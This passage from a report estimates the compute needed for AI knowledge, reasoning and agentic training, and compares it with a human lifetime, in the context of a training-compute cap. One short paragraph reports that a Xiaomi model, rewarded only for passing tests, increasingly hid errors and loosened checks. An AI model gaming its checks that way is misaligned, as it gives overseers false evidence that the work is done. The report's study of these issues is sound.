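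Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained small models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorizing them. As the dataset grew, the amount a model memorized rose and then leveled off at its capacity. In models with at most 7 million parameters, doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

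The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for networks that memorized random labels. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits is the most relevant to world knowledge, because it counts facts that a model can use to answer questions.

### From bits to FLOP

Suppose a model has to store K facts of b bits each, and sees each fact E times in passages of t tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, it needs N = Kb/2 parameters and D = KEt tokens. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives:

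C ≈ 6ND = 6 × (Kb/2) × KEt = 3bEtK²

For a billion facts of 50 bits, each seen 1,000 times in passages of 20 tokens:

C ≈ 3 × 50 × 1,000 × 20 × (10⁹)² = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is an illustration and doesn't describe any real model. The total is about 15 million times the training compute of RAPTOR, the policy that flies many kinds of drone, and about 1/170 of Grok 4's. The inputs are also debatable. Fifty bits is roughly the information about one of the invented people, whose biographies are about 70 tokens long rather than the 20 assumed here. Using 70 would raise the total to about 10²⁵ FLOP.

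The training conditions matter even more. The table applies the storage rates from Allen-Zhu and Li's other experiments to the same billion facts.

| Training text and network | Bits per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 25 billion | 20 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Facts only, 100 exposures | 1 | 50 billion | 2 trillion | 6 × 10²³ |
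| One-eighth facts, 100 exposures | 0.05 | 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| One-eighth facts, 100 exposures, useful text marked | 0.5 | 100 billion | 16 trillion | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| Facts only, 1,000 exposures, 32 experts | 1.5 | 33 billion (2.9 billion in use) | 20 trillion | 3 × 10²³ |

If a model sees each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, it must be twice as large to store the same facts, but it reads a tenth as much text, so training takes a fifth of the compute. A developer who fills every parameter to capacity therefore uses more training compute than necessary, although the smaller model takes less compute to run.

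Most text on the internet is less dense with useful facts than these biographies. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures as they did without the junk. Starting each useful passage with a marker, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", reduced that loss to a factor of two, even though the models weren't told which passages were useful.

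The last row of the table shows a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts. It used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary model of the same total size.

Compute grows with the square of the number of facts, K, because storing twice as many facts takes both twice the parameters and twice the text. A cap 100 times lower would therefore allow a tenth as many facts. This relationship also assumes that every token passes through a fixed share of the parameters and that one model stores everything. If developers could keep adding experts without using more parameters per token, compute would grow only in proportion to K. If they split the facts evenly among ten separate models, each model would take a hundredth of the compute and all ten together would take a tenth, but the system would need a way to direct each question to the right model.

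Storing textbook knowledge takes little compute by this method. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks contain fewer than 14 billion bits. On the assumptions in the table's first row, a model could store that much after about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than GPT-3's training took. On the assumptions in the row that requires the most compute, it would take about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If these estimates are roughly right, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP wouldn't prevent a model from storing textbook knowledge.

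### Testing real models on obscure facts

Real training text repeats some facts millions of times and mentions others only once or twice. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tests how many of the rarer facts models retain, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when a particular university, museum or bridge was founded or opened. Others name a computer scientist and ask for their field and a detail such as a paper or a co-author.

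Six reference models of increasing size determined the tiers. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model could answer it but the second couldn't. Li removed 89 ambiguous questions and scored 201 models from 27 developers on the rest.

The score rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size among 93 open-weight models (models whose parameters are public). The models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and size explained 91% of the variation in their scores.

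Li argues that facts like these can't be compressed. Training can give a model a shorter way to solve equations, but the model can't work out by reasoning when a small museum opened. Even if it can narrow the date to the last 500 years, storing the exact year takes about nine more bits.

If Li is right, newer models shouldn't retain more facts than older models of the same size. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and found that scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An earlier analysis found that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, which would imply a gain of 1.3 points a month. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, did rise, by about 2 points a month at a given size.

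Some of the close fit between score and size comes from how Li built the test. Li removed about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model answered them correctly and a larger one didn't, which favors questions that larger models do better on. But scores on SimpleQA, an independent test of short factual questions, fit size almost as well and hardly changed over time, although only ten models had usable scores. Refusals also distort the results. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.6, and Li thinks this is mainly because it declines to answer more often.

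The lack of improvement over time also doesn't prove that models have reached a storage limit. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all of Wikipedia. Yet Li's third tier starts with facts that a model of about that size couldn't recall, and many of them come from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. Real models must use much of their capacity for something else, or these facts must appear too rarely in their training text. A developer might therefore fit more facts into the same number of parameters by choosing or rewriting the training text, even if the facts can't be compressed.

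Li's results on people and places suggest that how often a fact appears in training data strongly affects whether a model learns it. Models recognized computer scientists with at least 10,000 citations 59% of the time, compared with 7% for those with fewer than 100. For well-known places and institutions, models got names right 73% of the time but founding years only 47% of the time. Every text about a famous bridge includes its name, but few include the year it opened.

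Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the number in use did (R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41). Extra experts therefore seem to add room for facts without a proportional increase in training compute.

### A small model that reasons well

*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that does about as well on mathematics and programming as some models hundreds of times larger. The researchers, at the Chinese company Sina Weibo, started with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model for programming. They trained it first to imitate solutions written by stronger models, then with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, giving the most weight to problems the model solved about half the time.

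The table shows its scores in percent on AIME 2026 (a US high-school mathematics competition), LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) and GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
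| Gemini 3 Pro | — | 91.7 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

The other models' scores come from published reports and leaderboards, so the test conditions may have differed. But VibeThinker-3B also passed 123 of 128 attempts at problems from programming contests held in April and May 2026, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 111. Because the contests were so recent, VibeThinker-3B is unlikely to have simply memorized the solutions.

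Xu and colleagues suggest that developers can compress reasoning into a small set of reusable procedures, while broad knowledge needs many parameters to store separate facts. GPQA-Diamond scores are weak evidence that knowledge needs many parameters. Qwen3.5-4B is nearly as small as VibeThinker-3B and scored six points higher, and Li found that scores on this test rise quickly without an increase in model size. Scores evidently depend on reasoning as well as stored facts, so Li's probes are better evidence for the claim about knowledge.

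A small number of parameters doesn't mean a small amount of compute, because developers often train small models on a huge amount of text. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. If VibeThinker's base model saw 15 to 25 trillion tokens, then:

C ≈ 6 × 3 × 10⁹ × (1.5 to 2.5) × 10¹³ ≈ 2.7 to 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about as much compute as GPT-3's training used, and more than twice Epoch AI's figure for AlphaStar. The total doesn't include the later training or the compute used to train the stronger models whose solutions VibeThinker-3B imitated. Still, it is less than a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. A cap meant to prevent strong mathematical reasoning would have to be far below the compute used to train frontier models.

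### Where knowledge and reasoning overlap

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to measure knowledge and reasoning separately. They had 15 models answer exam questions immediately, then again after reasoning step by step. They used the immediate score as a measure of knowledge and the improvement as a measure of reasoning.

When the models answered immediately, scores rose steadily with size, from 54% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 80% for one with 32 billion. Reasoning lowered the smallest model's score by 4 points, but raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters by 4 and that of the 32-billion-parameter model by only 1.5. On average, reasoning raised scores by 19 points in mathematics and lowered them by 3 in political science.

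Larger models had less to gain from reasoning because they already got more questions right. But QwQ, a model with 32 billion parameters trained specifically to reason, gained 7.9 points. So the small gain for the ordinary model of that size may reflect its training more than the value of extra parameters.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that an immediate answer doesn't draw on everything a model has stored, contrary to another of the method's assumptions. The paper tested three models on simple factual questions with reasoning on and off, and gave each model many attempts. With reasoning on, the models found correct answers they almost never reached otherwise. For Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, reasoning nearly doubled the chance that at least one of many answers was correct.

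Even when Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with meaningless repetitions of "Let me think", its accuracy on that set rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Recalling related facts helped more, though errors in those facts made a wrong final answer more likely. Computation at run time can therefore bring out knowledge that a quick test misses, but it can't supply a fact that the model never stored and can't work out.

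### Looking facts up instead

A model doesn't have to store every fact if it can consult documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for passages related to a question and puts them in the model's prompt. The option of looking facts up is the main objection to the claim that world knowledge takes a lot of training compute.

Building an index is much cheaper than memorizing the contents. Wikipedia and the textbooks in Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate come to about 20 billion words, or some 27 billion tokens. A common way to index text is to run a model over it once and store numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. With a model of 8 billion parameters, this takes:

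2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 2.7 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 1/500 of the 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP needed to store the same material in a model's parameters. It also counts as running a model, so a cap on training compute wouldn't cover it.

Chan, Nanni and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models*, applied the approach to the British health service's web pages on medical conditions. They trained existing Qwen models to reason about the retrieved pages, using example questions and reasoning from larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. They report accuracy close to frontier models in this domain. The extra training for their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 80 GPU-hours, which is at most 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the chips' top speed.

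A model with only 4 billion parameters can do well on some tests if it can search repeatedly. The model in *LiteResearcher* (2026) scored 71.3% on the text questions in GAIA, a test that involves several steps of searching and reasoning, compared with 71.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025. These results show that a system can answer questions about the world without having memorized most of the answers.

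### What a search still requires

Retrieval improves accuracy most when a model already has some competence. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on different amounts of text, then gave them collections of different sizes to search. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in small models with little training, but on most of the multiple-choice tests it raised accuracy most in larger models with more training. These results can differ because a retrieved passage can raise the probability a model gives the correct answer without raising it above the probabilities of the wrong ones.

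When the collection contained only text the models had already trained on, they kept 72% to 92% of the gain, so most of the benefit didn't come from new information. The models had evidently failed to retain or recall much of that text, which is another reason not to equate training on a text with storing its facts. Returns diminished quickly as the collection grew, and a collection with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain. The study tested only one round of search, with five passages per question, so an agent that can revise its search might benefit more.

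Repeated search is difficult too. BrowseComp questions have answers that are hard to find, and a search may cover more than 20 pages. Without a separate memory, LiteResearcher scored between 20% and 28% because its prompt often filled up. Two other agents of the same size scored 24% (*AgentCPM-Explore*, 2026) and 30% (*RE-TRAC*, 2026). A larger model scored 66% on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions (*Step 3.5 Flash*, 2026). These systems differ in training and software as well as size, so the gap can't be attributed to stored knowledge alone.

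The searcher also has to know what to look for and which result to trust. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a similar test based on Korean topics, documents models that searched in the wrong direction or found a relevant page and then followed the wrong lead from it. A larger store of knowledge doesn't always prevent such mistakes. On open-ended research questions, Step 3.5 Flash tended to rely on stored knowledge when it should have searched further, according to its developers.

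Background knowledge also helps a searcher spot what a document leaves out. A model that knows no chemistry could find instructions for a reaction, but it would have trouble noticing a missing step or recognizing that two sources used different names for the same substance. It could look up each unfamiliar term, but it would first have to suspect a problem.

No one knows how little knowledge a model can store and still search well. The agents with 4 billion parameters suggest that modest competence requires at most roughly that many. If their base models were trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, each took about 4 × 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, or one to three times GPT-3's training compute, not counting any training in how to search.

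## How language models become agents, and what that costs

A second stage of training turns a model that predicts text into one that works through tasks. Developers let a pretrained model attempt multi-step tasks with tools such as a search engine or a code editor, and reward it when it succeeds. This stage has usually taken much less compute than pretraining, although its share of training compute seems to be growing.

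### From predicting text to finishing a task

A pretrained model can continue almost any document, including a programmer's notes on fixing a bug, but its training never rewarded it for getting a bug fixed. The second stage usually has four steps:

1. Imitate. The model trains on records of successful work, often by a stronger model.
2. Attempt. It tries a new task several times. In each attempt it reasons in text, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it finishes or runs out of space.
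3. Grade. A program checks the outcome, for example by running tests on the finished code.
4. Update. Reinforcement learning favors the better attempts, and the model returns to step 2.

One common method gives attempt i the following weight, called its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r is the reward for each attempt at the same task. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and earn 1 point each, every success gets a weight of +1.73 and every failure −0.58. If all 16 fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that a language model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward, which is why developers always pretrain first.

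*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows what the second stage can add. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, skipping the imitation step and rewarding only correct answers in the right format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. R1-Zero had learned to keep working and go back over its steps, because doing so produced more correct answers. These habits may not have originated in this training, since the base model's pretraining data already included examples of reasoning.

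R1-Zero worked on problems alone, but an agent also has to respond to what its tools return. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models, Pro and Flash, that the Chinese company Xiaomi trained mostly on programming tasks. During reinforcement learning, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. In a related experiment, a model's score in three harnesses it hadn't trained with rose from about 50% to 66%, so some of what it learned carried over to other interfaces.

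A persistent model can also pursue the wrong goal. When Xiaomi trained a model to pass tests but didn't grade the quality of its code, the model increasingly hid errors and loosened checks. Xiaomi added a second model that inspected the attempts and ranked the successful ones.

### What share of the compute the second stage takes

DeepSeek has published the GPU time for both stages. The figures for the base model come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

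| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model, V3 | 2,664,000 |
| Teaching it to handle longer texts | 119,000 |
| V3's own later training | 5,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 |
| Creating examples for R1 | 5,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 |

The last three rows add up to 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the GPU time that went into V3. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, they cost $294,000.

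Xiaomi spent more on reinforcement learning, $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. It published the models' sizes and token counts but not the cost of pretraining. If its pretraining was as efficient as DeepSeek's and cost the same per hour, it came to about $12 million for Pro and $7 million for Flash. On that estimate, reinforcement learning cost 21% as much as pretraining for Pro and 13% for Flash.

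These percentages are rough. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a wider range of efficiencies and prices, which would put Pro's figure between 6% and 29%. If the true figure is near 6%, the share has hardly grown since R1.

Shares of spending also overstate shares of FLOP. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses less of a chip's top speed than pretraining does, because the model spends much of the time generating its attempts. Pro learned from roughly 3 billion tokens per update, and Xiaomi's timeline covers 30 updates. If that was the whole run, the model generated and learned from about 10¹¹ tokens. With two operations per parameter in use to generate each token and the usual six to learn from it, the totals are:

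Reinforcement learning: 8 × 4.2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.4 × 10²² FLOP

Pretraining: 6 × 4.2 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

By this count, the second stage took about 0.4% as much compute as the first. The true figure is higher, because the count leaves out the grader, discarded attempts and the extra arithmetic that very long transcripts require. It also leaves out a "mid-training" stage, in which Xiaomi's models imitated recorded agents before reinforcement learning began.

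Training a narrower agent takes far less compute. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes models that learned to plan trips, using up to 60 tool calls per attempt. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, went through 1,000 tasks five times, making eight attempts at each task per pass and using at most 30,000 tokens per attempt. This training took at most about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, around a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to pretrain a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens. The total excludes compute used for the much larger model whose solutions the 7-billion-parameter model first imitated.

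Reinforcement learning's share of training compute may be much larger in frontier models. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had scaled reinforcement learning to about the size of pretraining, though it didn't publish the FLOP for each stage.

Shen and colleagues trained small models to play chess to study how developers should divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. In the simplified mathematical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining also gets the largest share. Reinforcement learning's best share in that model first rises with the budget and then falls, so the recent growth needn't continue indefinitely.

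### How little information a reward carries

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are fairly predictable from context, so Ord estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

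In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grade, the model has to finish a whole attempt to find out one thing. If it succeeds with probability p, the grade carries this many bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information gained from learning whether an attempt succeeded is highest, at 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and 0.08 bits at 99%. Longer attempts spread that information over more tokens.

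| Training | Tokens per grade | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | — | about 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on hard mathematics | over 10,000 | under 0.0001 |
| Reinforcement learning on long agentic tasks | about 1 million | under 0.000001 |

On these figures, pretraining offers at least 30,000 times as much information per token as the mathematics training and 3 million times as much as the agentic training.

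Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may retain less. Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter suggests that it retains much less. Ord puts GPT-4 at about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens, so at that rate it could have kept at most 0.2 bits per token. Even then, pretraining would provide 200,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning on long tasks.

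Ord's argument helps explain what reinforcement learning changed in R1-Zero. DeepSeek graded about 5.3 million of R1-Zero's answers. At one bit each, the grades contain less than a megabyte of information, enough to specify about 110,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. Pretraining offered the base model about 4 × 10¹³ bits. Because the grades contained too little information to supply a large store of new facts, most of the large gain in mathematics must have come from using existing knowledge better.

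Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether a proof works matters more to a mathematician than the exact wording of a hasty online comment, and pretraining uses compute on both. Developers can get more than one bit from an attempt by giving partial credit or, as Xiaomi does, by ranking successful attempts. But a grader would have to provide an enormous amount of detail to make up a factor of 200,000.

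Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in great depth but teaches breadth poorly. Pretraining on the internet covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, from Ming dynasty politics to fashion advice. Reinforcement learning improves a model mainly in the subjects for which developers have built tasks. If he is right, using reinforcement learning to teach breadth would require graded tasks in each new area and the compute to train on them.

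Xiaomi's choices fit this view. About 68% of its reinforcement learning tasks involved programming. Afterwards, it had the model learn from specialized teacher models in areas where success is hard to check, such as scientific research. The improvement on unfamiliar harnesses shows some transfer, but only between programming setups, which is much narrower than transfer between programming and medicine.

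In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates from OpenAI's results that matching the gain from 100 times as much computation at run time takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He thinks the early gains came fast because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind this estimate is thin, and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly.

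### Do agency and general capability rise together?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Some of the agreement only reflects progress over time, since a model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 at almost anything. Epoch AI warns that this inflates correlations for benchmarks that span several years.

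Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for patterns in such scores. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains. The data covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch estimated missing scores from the five most similar cases.

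The first component accounted for about half the variance. All of its main weights were positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model gets a high value by doing well across the tests. These include science questions, mathematics, games and SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix real software. Success at agentic tasks therefore partly reflects general capability.

The second component gave positive weights to agentic tests, such as office work (0.42) and operating a computer (0.35 to 0.37), and negative weights to understanding video (−0.35) and very hard mathematics (−0.26). Anthropic's Claude models had the five highest values on this component, which explains the title. The component was only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with components from random data.

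The second component measures the balance between a model's abilities after removing its general level. GPT-5 had one of the five lowest values, but a low value doesn't mean that a model is a poor agent. Epoch reads the component as slight evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately. Anthropic, for example, concentrated on agentic programming, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

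The main weakness of this analysis for the question of compute is that it includes only language models, whose developers were improving pretraining and agentic training at the same time. One large component could therefore come from a single underlying ability or from companies working on everything at once. The benchmarks also don't separate skill from goal-directedness, which Everitt and colleagues had to measure with specially built tasks.

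Aguirre thinks that pushing any one of autonomy, generality or intelligence very hard tends to raise the other two. He suspects it would be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that people couldn't easily make autonomous. As possible precautions, he suggests training systems with deliberately weak planning or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. He gave a 90% chance that AI would reach human-level agency by combining existing models with known techniques, and a 5% chance that scaling alone would be enough.

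His remark fits language models better than narrow systems such as Swift, which races drones. A short round of further training can turn a broad language model into an agent, but Swift wouldn't become broad with more racing practice.

### A cheap addition or an expensive base

One reading of this evidence is that turning a language model into an agent takes much less compute than training the base model. R1's later training took about 5% as much GPU time as its base model, and the travel planner's took a far smaller share. VibeThinker-3B, the small reasoning model, shows that even the base model can require only modest compute when the problems require few facts.

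On the other reading, useful agency in open settings consists largely of knowledge and skills the base model already has. An agent fixing unfamiliar software has to know the programming language, guess what the customer meant and recognize an error message. Xiaomi's Pro model had already reached 80% of its final DeepSWE score before reinforcement learning began, though some of that came from training it to imitate agents rather than from pretraining.

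The chess experiments test this second reading more directly, because Shen and colleagues could vary pretraining while using the same method for the later stages. Over the range they studied, the score R rose with reinforcement learning compute C roughly as follows:

R = R_ref + B × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Models with more pretraining started with higher scores and had a larger B, so they gained more from the same increase in reinforcement learning. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

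Reinforcement learning made the chess models much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first try. For the larger models, it hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 tries would succeed, which suggests that they could already find most of the solutions and learned to choose them more reliably. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led the models to correct moves they had almost never made before, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

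Both readings can be true, because the first covers only the cost of turning an existing model into an agent, while the second covers building the whole agent from scratch. Few developers have to do the latter. Xiaomi, for example, has released a model with 9 billion parameters, along with training tasks and reinforcement learning software, so others can train an agent without pretraining a model themselves.

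## Whether generality must be expensive

Pretraining accounts for most of the compute in a language-model agent. Broad competence may require that much compute however a system acquires it, or only when developers use today's methods. If only today's methods require it, a better one could produce a general system under a fixed compute cap. The main reason to think the methods are responsible is that people become general learners with what is probably much less computation than a frontier training run.

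### The compute in a human lifetime

To estimate the computation behind a person's learning, multiply the brain's speed by the time the person has been alive. Carlsmith gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. In a summary for the funder Open Philanthropy, he writes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match human performance. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, which gives:

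10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | Relative to Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low) | 10²² | 1/50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (central) | 10²⁴ | 1/500 |
| 10¹⁷ (high) | 10²⁶ | 1/5 |
| 10²¹ (Carlsmith's chance of needing more is under 10%) | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times as much |

The central estimate of a lifetime's compute, 10²⁴ FLOP, isn't expensive. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) estimates that compute for the largest runs around 2020 cost one dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a lifetime's worth would have cost $10 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites hardware improvements that increase the compute a dollar buys by a factor of about 1.3 each year, which would lower the cost to about $2 million by 2026.

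These figures describe a learner that nobody knows how to build. People also seem to learn more from each experience than neural networks do. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* uses scaling laws to calculate that a network would need 10¹² to 10²⁶ training examples to match whatever a brain can do in one second. A 32-year-old has lived for only about 10⁹ seconds. The estimate is meant as an upper bound, and its scaling laws were out of date by 2022, so the true gap could be much smaller.

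### Byrnes's case for a cheaper algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argued in 2025 that a different kind of learning algorithm could reach general intelligence with very little compute. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as about 100 million similar units that start out more or less random and learn from experience. The design has to fit in a small genome that also specifies the rest of the body, and it differs little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet the same design lets people farm, do science and build rockets, which their ancestors didn't evolve to do. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple general learning algorithm that researchers haven't found yet.

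He thinks language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but doesn't take them much beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would instead have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games.

Byrnes guesses that training such a system would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. He expects developers to use about ten H100s, a common data-center chip, for a couple of weeks. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, that comes to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, close to the upper bound on the compute used to train the Stratego agent Ataraxos.

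One objection is that companies have spent enormous sums on AI and would probably have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can take a long time to discover, and gives wheels on suitcases as an example. So the algorithm could exist without having been found, but this doesn't show that anyone is close to finding it. Byrnes guesses it will take 5 to 25 years, and says nobody really knows.

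His further guess that a single gaming GPU would be enough is harder to accept. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times the memory of an RTX 3090, so the guess holds only if a machine can do without most of that detail. Even if he is wrong about this, the argument matters for a cap, because a method that needed 10²⁴ FLOP, at most a hundred times his figure, would still fit under a cap of 10²⁵.

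### Tiny networks that solve ARC puzzles

Recent results on the ARC puzzles could be read as a small step toward general intelligence that needs little compute. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with 7 million parameters. TRM keeps a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times and then revises the draft.

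TRM did better than several much larger language models of its time on the public versions of two ARC tests:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | — | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Training took about three days on four H100s. That is at most 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/500,000 of Grok 4's training compute. The paper won first place among those submitted to the 2025 ARC Prize, according to the competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

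But TRM's training was very narrow. It trained only on puzzles of this type. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 variants of each puzzle by changing the colors and rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids. Each variant had its own label, a list of numbers that the model learned during training. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public copy of the model that solved 40% of the puzzles. When they replaced each label with a blank or random one, the model solved none of them.

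They suggest that each label may retrieve a procedure for its puzzle, although they didn't check this by looking inside the network. A person can solve a new ARC puzzle without a label. Some of the score also came from computation at run time. The model answered 1,000 variants of each puzzle, and the most common answer was used. With a single attempt per puzzle, it solved 29%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku and for mazes. The design that solved 87% of very hard Sudokus solved no mazes, even after training on them. TRM is therefore good evidence that some kinds of reasoning take little compute, but it is little evidence about how much compute generality needs. It also illustrates Chollet's warning that developers can produce skill at a task by supplying enough data, even on a test he designed to measure something broader.

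### How quickly the compute requirement falls

A cap could also lose its grip without any new kind of algorithm, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. People usually call this algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers the name misleading, since better data contributes too. Estimates of the rate differ widely:

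| Estimate | Period | Ability measured | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Recognizing objects in photographs | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Predicting text | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | To 2025 | Scores on many benchmarks | About 6 times |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | An index of ten benchmarks | 16 to 60 times |

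The first row comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found, from more than 200 results on predicting text, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The 90% interval is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction by a factor of 1.5 to 64.

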